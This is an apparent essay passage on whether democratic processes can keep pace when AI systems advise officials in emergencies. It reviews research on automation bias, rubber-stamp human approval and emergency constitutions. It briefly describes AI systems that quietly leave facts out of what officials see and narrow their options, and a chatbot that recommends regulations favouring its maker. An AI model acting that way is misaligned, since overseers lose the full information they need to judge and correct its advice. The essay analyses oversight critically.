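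Accountability mostly comes after the order, so even a two-year inquiry does not delay it. But accountability also requires the official to understand the decision when making it. Engin and colleagues distinguish an answerable system from an accountable person. An AI system is answerable if engineers can log its outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance, but only a person or an institution can bear responsibility and face dismissal or defeat. An official who signs without understanding the AI's reasons can repeat them to a committee later, but is then only appearing to take responsibility. Accountability therefore requires at least the minutes the official needs, before giving the order, to understand the recommendation well enough to defend or reject it.

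Australia's Robodebt scheme cut out time for human review, although it was routine administration with no crisis to justify haste. The government sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients and progressively removed the staff who had reviewed them. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, to establish who was accountable.

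The forum also needs to be able to follow the answers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a 2026 preprint, uses central banks as an example of experts who hold delegated power and still answer for it. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the politicians who question them, but the preprint attributes the success of the arrangement to the gap being bounded. If an AI system's abilities far exceeded everyone else's, a longer hearing might not help. Step 2 assumes that people can form a sound view if they get enough time, and that may be false for some future recommendations.

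Contesting a crisis measure is useful only if the challenge reaches somebody who can change the measure while a change still helps. Suppose a ministry's two-day order covers a hospital that believes its machines are clean. The hospital has to hear of the order, check the machines, find out whom to call and persuade that person. If this takes six hours, the hospital gets back most of the two days, but if the ministry replies on the third day, the order has run out. Six hours may still be too long for a patient whose heart operation the order cancels. The time available for a challenge therefore depends on how long the measure lasts and how much of its harm can be undone.

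Some objections cannot arise until the government has acted many times. Engin and colleagues give the example of a welfare system in which people can challenge each decision, but the decisions together put particular groups at a disadvantage. Suppose the health ministry issues 40 disconnection orders over a bad winter, each of them defensible, and most of the cancelled operations are in the region with the oldest computers. No hospital could have seen that pattern from the first order. An AI system could find it quickly, but only once the records existed.

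Step 2 therefore holds for consent, accountability and contestation, but nearly all the time they need can come after the official signs.

### Whether an AI could do it for people

The argument needs step 3, because otherwise a fast enough AI could do the learning, judging and objecting too. Engel mentions that election campaigns may build "digital twins" of a population, simulated people on whom they can test messages. A health ministry could do the same with the hospital order and estimate within a minute that, say, 71 per cent of the public would approve. The estimate might be accurate, and it would help the official predict the reaction, but none of the people it describes would have authorised the order.

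Helping people to act is different from acting in their place. When a lawyer drafts a hospital's appeal, it is still the hospital's appeal, because the hospital instructed the lawyer and can withdraw the instruction. The same is true when an AI system drafts the appeal in ten seconds. Step 3 therefore rules out only substitutes that people have not instructed, and leaves a lot of room for tools that help them understand a measure and respond sooner.

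It is harder to say whether people could knowingly hand over the whole judgment. Zeynep Engin and David Hand argued in 2025 that they could not do so for some government decisions, which the pair called the "non-delegable core". The 2026 article, which they wrote with others, develops the idea. The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need a moral judgment that nobody could fully specify in advance. A human with authority must be present in the act of deciding, not just supervise from a distance or review the output later.

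Engin and colleagues claim that authorisation is a relationship between humans, so a chain of authority that ends in an algorithm does not lead to anybody who can bear responsibility. This claim does not depend on how good the algorithm's output is, and they leave open whether machines can judge as well as people. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, by contrast, argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom, an objection that a better computer might one day overcome. On Engin and colleagues' account, the hospital order belongs in the core because it coerces hospitals and some of its effects on patients will be permanent.

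Engin and colleagues also describe an accountability-capability paradox. The better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify overruling it. In their view, deferring to the system amounts to delegating to it. An official with an hour to decide and a recommendation from a system that was right the last 50 times will feel strong pressure to defer. Experiments are needed to test whether human approval under such pressure is a meaningful check.

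The first of three objections is that humans write the rules the system follows, so its decisions are already human decisions. The reply is that the decisions in the core are those that rules written in advance do not settle. When a system applies a principle to a case that nobody foresaw, the people who wrote the principle have not decided that case.

Engin and colleagues put a decision in the core if it either uses coercive power or needs judgment that nobody could specify in advance, but this reply covers only the second kind. Traffic lights, which Engel notes replaced policemen long ago, order drivers to stop with no human present when the decision is made. Few people find them illegitimate, presumably because somebody could fully specify the decision in advance. A rule such as "cut off any hospital computer that sends out this exact virus" might be closer to a traffic light than to a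 judgment, but an order to disconnect a whole region, including clean hospitals, is not.

The first objection also assumes that the right humans wrote the rules. Engel and his colleagues put moral dilemmas to four leading language models. In one, the choice was whether to save five patients at the expense of another who would otherwise survive. Claude, made by Anthropic, was very reluctant to do so, while the other three models were quite willing. The dilemmas were artificial, and newer models may answer differently. Still, the hospital order also trades some patients' interests against others', and a ministry that picks one supplier over another may unknowingly be picking a view on that trade that no legislature has voted on.

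The second objection is that another AI system could oversee the first. Engin and colleagues reply that this lengthens the chain of authorisation without ending it in a person. The reply seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't weaken the practical case for a second system. If the two systems disagree, the official learns that there is something to ask about.

They consider the third objection the strongest. It holds that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this but reply that it improves what the system does without changing who answers for it. Accepting it weakens their argument more than it appears to, because contestation is one of the three conditions in step 1. A hospital that gets a clear explanation and a corrected order within the hour may be better off than one that gets a minister's apology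 months later. Step 3 is convincing about consent and about accountability, where somebody has to bear the blame. It is much less convincing about contestation, because an AI system might do most of the explaining and some of the correcting, provided that a person can still change the result.

### Tempo as a matter of design

Even if people must do these things themselves, that does not determine how long they must take. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, criticises writers on acceleration, including Scheuerman and Rosa, for judging democracy too slow on the basis of one stylised model. He also doubts that speed is the main difficulty. Governments have handled climate change badly although it has developed slowly, and they can sometimes regulate investment decisions that companies make very quickly.

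Saward argues that democracies set the pace of their decisions when they design their institutions. They can build in pauses for public comment or a pilot, require a committee to examine a bill, put the question to a citizens' jury, or move decisions down to towns and associations. Politicians also influence how fast decisions seem to be moving. A mayor may announce urgent action in public and consult carefully in private, or look calm while rushing a decision through. In an emergency, hiding the rush would do more damage, because people who think there is plenty of time will not object until it is too late.

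Much of the old slowness was accidental. Scheuerman's 2002 article ends by doubting the contrast between slow deliberation and fast executives. Early legislators had to travel for days to meet, and letters could take weeks to arrive. Modern executives consist of many competing offices that can be very slow. Saward's point could be applied to the hospitals. Parliament might require that any disconnection order lasting more than a day go to a standing committee of nine members who can meet by video within the hour. That would make some consent and questioning possible within the official's deadline.

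However, a committee of nine is quick because it leaves out everybody else. Saward accepts that highly centralised democracies can decide fast, but he asks at what point minimal democracy becomes a sham. Most of his own devices add time, and he wrote about democracy in general and did not test any of them in an emergency. He agrees that deliberation is slow because different interests need to have their say and people sometimes need to change their minds. He therefore keeps the minimum in step 4 but shows that the nature of democracy does not determine its length. A country chooses the length, within limits, and can make it too short or too long.

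### The cost of arriving late

The four steps cover what a government loses by moving too fast but not what it loses by moving too slowly. In *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen proposes that democracies facing rapid change have a dilemma. In his view, they can either bypass their procedures to decide faster, or keep the procedures and fail to solve the problem. He thinks both are likely to deepen an already high disenchantment with democracy. Zielonka is blunter about the second danger, writing that a sluggish response to a pandemic would amount to a crime.

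Van Kersbergen's text is a research proposal, so the dilemma is a hypothesis he planned to test in eight democracies. An experiment that Engel describes gives it a little support. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to charitable and other organisations on a list of ten. They could pay a small sum for some influence over which organisations received the money. The more influence a scheme offered, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax, so they seemed to value having a say. But most participants also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred.

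If citizens in an emergency think the same way as the study's participants, many would forgive a ministry that skipped a vote and stopped the virus, but not one that held the vote and failed to keep hospitals running. However, the participants were mostly students deciding about donations, and no one's operation depended on their choices.

A defender of the floor can answer that disenchantment is about perceived legitimacy, while step 1 is about the right to decide. That answer works against the experiment but less well against the dilemma, because a government that lets people die while it completes its procedures has arguably failed at something its right to rule depends on. Even Bernard Williams put security first. Van Kersbergen's point therefore damages the strict reading of step 4, on which no emergency could ever justify going below the floor. It does less damage to the looser reading,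 on which going below the floor does some harm and a government has to show that waiting would have done more.

### A floor under the process or under the first act

The dilemma looks worst if everything in step 1 has to happen before the government acts. Step 4 establishes only that if consent, accountability and contestation need some minimum time between them, the whole process must take at least that long. It does not establish that the first measure has to wait until the process is over. Accountability could not be complete before the first measure anyway, because there has to be some conduct to examine. The owner of Locke's demolished house cannot get a hearing while the street burns, but can demand compensation the next morning and ask whether the fire was really coming that way.

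The hospital order could run like this, assuming that a statute already gives the ministry the power.

| When | What happens | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Years before | Parliament passes the statute | Consent |
| Minute 0 | The AI system recommends a two-day disconnection | |
| Minute 35 | The official, having telephoned one hospital and asked the system for the best case against, signs and writes down the reasons | Accountability |
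| Hour 2 | A duty officer with power to grant exemptions hears the first objection | Contestation |
| Next afternoon | Parliament questions the minister and votes on whether the order should stand | Consent and accountability |
| Month 6 | An inquiry reports | Accountability |

The process takes six months from the recommendation, and the first act comes after 35 minutes. Faster analysis would hardly shorten the six months. It might shorten the 35 minutes a little but, by Engin and colleagues' argument, not below the time the official needs to understand what the order will do. That minimum is much shorter than the minimum for the process.

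This floor is not equally low for every act. A challenge cannot change an irreversible measure that has already been taken, so any contestation has to come first, and the two floors move together. Engin and colleagues make a related point about decisions that close off later challenges, for example by building a system into public infrastructure in a way that is very hard to undo. Once a house has been demolished, a family deported or the only copy of a hospital's records wiped, an appeal cannot restore what was lost. The disconnection is partly reversible, since technicians can reconnect the machines but a patient may not get a second chance at an operation.

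A crisis might also leave less than the minimum time the first act requires. If the virus would reach the next region in four minutes, no official could understand the recommendation and sign it in time. The ministry could then choose a smaller first act, such as blocking traffic between the two regions for half an hour, which does little lasting harm and gives the official time to think. That works only if a smaller act exists and somebody has prepared it.

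The longer process still limits later decisions. An official who signs after 35 minutes can plausibly say that Parliament was not available. If the ministry wants to extend the disconnection to a third day, the official will need a better reason than the speed of the virus, because Parliament will have met by then and the hospitals will have had time to object.

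## Human approval of AI recommendations under time pressure

Before signing the disconnection order at minute 35, the hospital official telephoned a hospital and asked the AI system for the best case against its own advice. A ministry in a greater hurry could skip these checks and still call the result a human decision because an official had formally approved the AI system's recommendation. This sign-off can take one second, so it adds almost nothing to the response time.

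Many laws encourage having a person approve AI recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions. The best known, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". An agency can escape such a rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve" every time. Another fourteen texts stressed that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and the remaining seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

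### What makes an approval meaningful

None of those seven texts defined the word precisely, but Green found three recurring ideas in them. Reviewers should have the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. In practice, an official with an hour to decide needs time to read the recommendation, information from another source, the competence to disagree and a workable way to refuse.

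Extra time is of limited use without a source of information other than the AI system. If everything an official knows about a virus comes from the system's summary, rereading it will not reveal that the system misread a report. Calling one hospital might, and so might reading a few of the original reports, provided that the official chooses which ones.

The hospital case requires competence in more than one field, because someone who understands computer networks may not know that a blood bank in the next town uses the same connection. The ministry could put a network engineer and a hospital manager on duty together. Making refusal a real option is harder. A "reject" button achieves little unless the ministry has a smaller measure ready, such as the half-hour block on traffic between regions. The official also needs to know that refusing for good reasons will not end their career.

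### Two minutes each

The time available for each approval depends on how many recommendations arrive and how many people review them. Suppose the attack is spreading and the AI system produces 120 recommendations an hour, one for each hospital or clinic. Four officials share the work. Each of them gets 30 recommendations an hour, which leaves two minutes for each. In general:

minutes per recommendation = 60 × reviewers ÷ recommendations per hour

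The officials' 240 minutes allow an average of two minutes for each of the 120 recommendations. At a reading speed of two minutes a page, an official could read one page and would then have to decide without checking anything. Even the two minutes assume that the recommendations arrive evenly and nobody rests. If each official takes a ten-minute break every hour, the average falls to one minute and 40 seconds. If instead 12 of the recommendations are difficult and need ten minutes each, they take up half of the 240 minutes and leave about 67 seconds for each of the others.

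A faster AI system makes this worse. At 1,200 recommendations an hour, the same four officials would have 12 seconds for each. The ministry would need 40 officials to give each recommendation two minutes, and 100 to give it five. It probably could not find 100 qualified people during an attack, but it could reduce the number of approvals. One official might examine a single order for a whole region, or the ministry might let the system make small, reversible changes on its own and save the officials' time for orders that cancel operations. With the second option, the ministry would openly give up human approval of some measures, which seems more honest than asking each official to approve 300 recommendations an hour.

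### How the choice narrows before the signature

An official who has two minutes to approve an AI recommendation sees it only after the system has chosen which facts to mention and which options to offer. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that officials can keep the final say while the practical conditions of judgment move to whoever, or whatever, filters the records and drafts the decision. Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, so busy people come to depend on the draft.

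Niu draws the argument from Chinese administrative history. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to bring some reports forward and hold others back, and so influenced which problems the emperor treated as urgent. The emperor still made the final decisions. The arrangement continued after the crisis ended.

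Something similar could happen during the hospital official's hour. Suppose that 12 of 300 incident reports mention that the infected machines all ran the same appointment-booking program. The AI system treats this as a minor detail and leaves it out. It then offers three options, disconnecting every hospital for one, two or three days. Switching off the booking program alone might have stopped the virus, but the official could spend the whole hour comparing the three options without learning of this one.

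Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that such administrations may absorb failures internally, where nobody outside can contest them. Making fewer mistakes would produce the same pattern, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is correct.

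*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) examines cities that let AI systems run public services and describes a related mistake, the "oversight fallacy". Officials review a system's outputs after its designers have fixed its data, its goals and the trade-offs between those goals. By choosing a supplier, for example, a ministry may have unknowingly decided how many cancelled operations the hospital system should accept to slow the virus by an hour. Santoro wants governments to set such limits before they deploy a system, including thresholds that trigger human review. His main example is an invented city, but the point applies well to emergencies, because ministers have time to discuss trade-offs before an attack and very little during one.

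Niu recommends "auditable friction" at the moment of approval, meaning deliberate pauses and records that someone can inspect later. In the hospital case, the system could list the reports it left out and log whether the official opened any. The official might still miss the booking program, but an inquiry could then find out why.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, may lead even a well-informed official to follow bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in a national-security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they were shown ten aircraft. Each was partly hidden,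 and participants had either seven or ten seconds to identify it. After answering, they usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent among those with the least, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answer less often than people who got them all wrong.

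These figures measure willingness to switch, and switching is sometimes sensible. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The analysis also combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so it does not show the effect of having three fewer seconds.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When only the trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, the statistically adjusted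 rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets did no better than the civilians on this. The cadets did pay more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for the civilians.

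Time pressure alone seems to increase reliance on AI advice less than one might expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on the diagnosis of tissue samples, compared the same 28 participants with and without a tight time limit. The average score for how far the AI's advice moved each person's answer rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure. More experienced participants relied on the advice less. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, which gives a little support to the worry in *Trusted Autonomy in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, that leaders will feel sure of information they have not fully understood.

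Other researchers have reported effects in the same direction, and *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies, going back to 1993, as robust evidence that people under time pressure rely more on outside tools. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. This is not necessarily a failure, because people need time to think about good advice before changing their minds. The same paper also describes an experiment in which people under pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own view. A ministry that wants speed will therefore be tempted to show the recommendation first, which makes it harder for officials to form an independent opinion.

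Having more at stake may not make officials safer reviewers than volunteers. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants with more at stake took longer but also tended to defer more to wrong advice. The greater deference was a trend in one experiment and may not hold up. If it does, a long pause before signing is weak evidence that an official has found a mistake in the advice.

### Clinicians and language models

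Some of the largest effects come from medicine, where AI advises professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

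The researchers made the product wrong far more often than a ministry would tolerate, so the figures do not predict how often real patients would be harmed. They do show how quickly specialists can become less vigilant after a run of good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found the same pattern more widely, in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The hospital official whose system has been right the last 50 times is in a similar position to the radiologists after their tenth mammogram.

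Only some of this research used language models, the kind of AI that a ministry would probably ask to draft an order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports on 13 family doctors who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model suggested diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

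The study also measured how often doctors repeated the assistant's mistakes. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it. The match was 38.8 per cent if the system had only recorded the suggestion in the background, which shows how often doctors make the same mistake unaided. The study was small, so the 17-point gap could be due to chance. The unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, and one of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

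Consultations with the assistant took 10.7 per cent longer. The doctors had more to read and think about, which may partly explain why they reached better answers. A government that introduces AI advice to speed up officials' decisions should not assume that good review will also take less time.

### Where review has helped

The evidence was already mixed by 2021, though Green judged that the vast majority of it counted against human oversight. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, but their overrides were not necessarily corrections. The judges typically overrode the algorithm to detain people it had recommended releasing, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

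The one clear exception in his survey was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and abuse, and child-welfare staff decide which ones to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, plausibly because they knew what the caller had said as well as the score. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers experiments with AI explanations, points in a similar direction. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and a strong incentive to finish quickly. In studies where experts did something close to their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent.

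Expertise does not remove the problem, as the radiologists showed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, experienced tutors gave the wrong answer 66 per cent of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for members of the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their choices. The effect of accountability is encouraging for governments, since they can decide whom an official answers to.

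The value of a review step also depends on the mistakes it adds. Suppose six of the 120 hourly recommendations are wrong. The four officials catch three of them, but they also refuse a tenth of the 114 good ones, which is about 11. The ministry then makes about 14 mistakes an hour, compared with six without review. The review is still worthwhile if a wrong order does at least four times as much harm as a wrong refusal. This is plausible for an order that cancels heart operations, but less so for one that blocks a suspicious email address for an hour.

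Green's other objection was that oversight rules make faulty algorithms look safe and let suppliers and agencies shift responsibility to junior staff. He proposed requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that human review of it works, and then win public approval before using it. Lawmakers have since at least recognised automation bias. The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when he wrote, became law in 2024 and will require high-risk systems to be designed to help overseers stay alert to the bias and override the output. Kahn and colleagues note that a 2025 draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias.

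Neither text requires an agency to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. A ministry could test this fairly cheaply by including deliberately wrong recommendations in an exercise with a realistic time limit and counting how many its officials approve. If they approve most of them, the ministry would know before an emergency that its sign-off gives very little protection against wrong recommendations.

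### Ninety seconds in the Emirates

In air defence, governments have shortened human approval about as far as they can. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (May 2026) reported a panel discussion in the United Arab Emirates where Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the National Operations Center at the country's emergency authority, said that response teams had often had only 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones. He said that technology supports the process "but people make the call".

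Ninety seconds may be enough for a genuine approval of this kind, because the question is narrow, crews can practise it hundreds of times, and commanders can settle the rules of engagement long before the launch. Operators can also refuse, and the panel heard of some who delayed an interception because there were civilians below. Someone deciding whether to order two regions' hospitals off the network would face a far less familiar question, affecting many more kinds of people, and could not rehearse it as thoroughly.

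However, the account comes from officials describing their own teams in public. It does not include how often the crews rejected their systems' recommendations, or whether they were right to do so. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a crew is alert or always agrees with the system.

Past accidents show that crews under time pressure can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, two accidents involving US Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in the automated tracking system and partly to the established practice of leaving the equipment on its automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Requiring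 human approval for each shot would not have prevented the second accident, because people made the decision to fire.

Claims about rushed approval also need checking. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested suspected militants as targets in Gaza, were probably wrong to allege that operators had only seconds to review each target. They think Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, an inquiry into those strikes would learn more by asking who set those levels and why than by timing the operators.

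### AI advice as cover from blame

Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the Emirates and a former deputy defence minister, told the same panel that if a system recommends a wrong decision, responsibility lies with "the person who presses the button". Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of very capable AI, sees an advantage in weakening that responsibility. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggested that politicians could cite trusted AI advice to "deflect blame" for controversial decisions.

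Shulman argues that fear of blame makes officials too cautious. A local official who hears of a strange new illness may play it down because raising the alarm could damage their career. If a trusted AI system has said that reporting it is reasonable, the official can report it and point to the advice. In the same way, a minister might pay early for a vaccine that could turn out to be useless. Shulman adds that if the public can see the advice too, a leader who ignores it will look much worse when things go wrong.

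Suppose the order to disconnect the hospitals was a mistake and a patient died. The official tells a parliamentary committee that the system recommended the order. The minister says that the ministry bought the system on expert advice. The supplier says that its product only makes recommendations and that an official approved this one. All three statements are true, but they don't explain why the region's hospitals lost their computers for two days, and they leave the committee with nobody to hold to account.

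The public advice that Shulman favours would also make refusal harder. If officials risk their careers by departing from the advice but not by following it, most will follow it, even when it is wrong. Their sign-off would then add little protection, even if they had time to read the recommendation and knew enough to see its flaws.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates blame for a bad result from the duty to explain a judgment. An official who checked a sensible recommendation and followed it should not lose a job because the virus turned out to be harmless. Shulman wants this protection, and without it few officials would sign anything in an emergency. But the official should still have to explain what the advice was, what checks there was time for and why it seemed to fit the case. Similarly, following a clinical guideline helps protect a doctor whose patient does badly,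 but the doctor still has to show that the guideline applied to that patient.

An official can rely on the system without responsibility disappearing if each person involved answers for a different decision. The ministry would have to record the advice and the official's reasons before the order takes effect, which could take two or three sentences. A named minister would answer for having chosen and tested the system, and the supplier would have to give its records to the committee. Parliament would also have to protect an official who refuses the advice for stated reasons as firmly as one who follows it.

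The protection for refusing is the hardest to provide, and it matters most when the advice is untrustworthy. Shulman acknowledges this danger with the example of a chatbot that recommends regulations favourable to its maker. If a system has a long record of good advice, "I telephoned a hospital and something sounded wrong" may seem a weak reason to refuse, even if refusing was right. Parliament could protect the official's job, but it could not stop newspapers or grieving relatives from blaming the official, so some of the pressure to sign would remain.

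## Consent given in advance and review after the decision

The main reply to the legitimacy floor is that governments should do the slow work of debate and review before the crisis and after the first measure. Officials could then act within minutes, and people could still authorise, question and challenge what they did. The hospital official has too much to decide in an hour partly because Parliament decided too little in advance. Legislators could have spent months debating whether the ministry may disconnect a hospital, on what evidence, for how long and at whose expense. Afterwards, an inquiry can spend months examining whether the official used the power well.

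### The usual sequence

Most versions of the reply have the same five steps. The hospital details here are invented.

1. Parliament passes a statute that names the triggers and the permitted measures. If engineers confirm the same malicious program at five hospitals in a region, the ministry may disconnect that region for up to two days.
2. When that happens, an official acts at once and publishes the reasons.
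3. Parliament meets within days and approves, changes or cancels the measure.
4. The measure lapses on a fixed date, its sunset, unless Parliament renews it.
5. Courts hear complaints, and the state compensates people who suffered unlawful or unusually heavy losses.

Only the second step has to fit into the official's hour, so the process as a whole meets a minimum that the first step does not have to meet on its own.

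The effect of a legislature's review depends largely on what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew a national emergency every year without asking Congress. To end one sooner, Congress has to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for his border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress voted to keep them, a president would need a majority for each renewal.

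### Rising majorities for renewal

In 2004, the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman worked out a detailed version of this sequence for terrorism. He thought terrorists could kill many people but could not take over the government of an established democracy. He worried more that politicians trying to reassure a frightened public would restrict civil liberties permanently. His "emergency constitution" would therefore make a state of emergency easy to declare and progressively harder to extend.

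| Period | Approval needed | Votes in a House of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | 0 |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 218 |
| Two months after that | 60 per cent | 261 |
| Two months after that | 70 per cent | 305 |
| Every further two months | 80 per cent | 348 |

Legislators who voted for the emergency in the first week could oppose it later without looking weak, because they could say they had supported it when it was needed. The president would need votes from the other party to renew the emergency, and so would have a reason to use the powers cautiously. Ackerman expected the need for those votes to tempt the government to hide its mistakes, so he would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. An inquiry controlled by the opposition would report within a year of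 the emergency's end.

The vote on the Patriot Act illustrates why the thresholds have to rise over time. The House passed it by 357 votes to 66 six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. That majority would have cleared even the 80 per cent threshold, so setting a high threshold in the first weeks would not have blocked the Act.

The same thresholds could end a state of emergency that is still needed. After about seven months, 88 members of a 435-member House could stop a renewal that all the others supported. Ackerman accepted that his scheme suits occasional attacks better than constant ones. A pandemic can last for years, and nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. Ackerman also recognised that officials might declare more emergencies once they had a convenient way to do so. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge replied in the same journal with *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004),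 which objected to the fashion for talking about leaving the US Constitution behind in times of peril.

South Africa had already adopted a simpler version. Under its post-apartheid constitution (Republic of South Africa, 1996), the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency beyond the first 21 days by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. Each vote must follow a public debate. The higher threshold did little to constrain the African National Congress after it won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, 26 more than it needed. The party won 159 seats in 2024, so it would now need 81 votes from other parties.

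South Africa's *State of Emergency Bill* (1997), which became the State of Emergency Act, gave the Assembly the power to strike down individual emergency measures. The Act also requires the president to publish reasons for declaring an emergency and to lay every regulation before Parliament. Many American legislatures lack the power to strike down single measures. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss, 2021) surveyed the emergency laws of all fifty states and found that they effectively let legislatures only continue or end an emergency as a whole. A legislature that wants to reopen one clinic must either end the whole emergency or leave the clinic shut.

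### Rehearsal

A statute can authorise an order that nobody knows how to carry out. In her 2011 book *Thinking in an Emergency*, Harvard professor Elaine Scarry argues that people can do much of the thinking for an emergency in advance, through practice. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she rejects the assumption that people must either think or act, because a good habit is itself a form of thought. She said in The Rumpus interview *Emergency Thinking* (2011) that "thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible."

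*Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry* (Frykholm, 2012), a review of Scarry's book, describes her four examples. People who have learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation can start chest compressions without debate, because others worked out the method years earlier. Neighbouring communities sign contracts that specify who will help whom in a fire or flood. Switzerland built fallout shelters for its entire population and assigned people tasks to practise. The fourth example is the US Constitution's rules on going to war, which Scarry thinks presidents have bypassed since the invention of nuclear weapons.

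Besides helping hospitals respond faster, rehearsing a disconnection would let people contest the plan before an order comes that they could not contest in time. For example, if a blood bank discovers during a rehearsal that it uses the same connection, it can ask the ministry for an exemption months before an attack, when the ministry has time to listen. This is especially useful for measures with permanent effects.

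Habits can also be bad. Frykholm notes that Scarry contrasts Aristotle and William James, who thought habit sharpens perception, with Montaigne and D. H. Lawrence, who thought it dulls the senses. An official who has approved the AI system's advice in 30 drills has practised approving it, unless some drills included deliberately wrong recommendations. Frykholm also doubts Scarry's claim that Americans would press for nuclear disarmament if they watched the government rehearse evacuating the president, and expects they would complain about the traffic instead.

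### Automatic triggers

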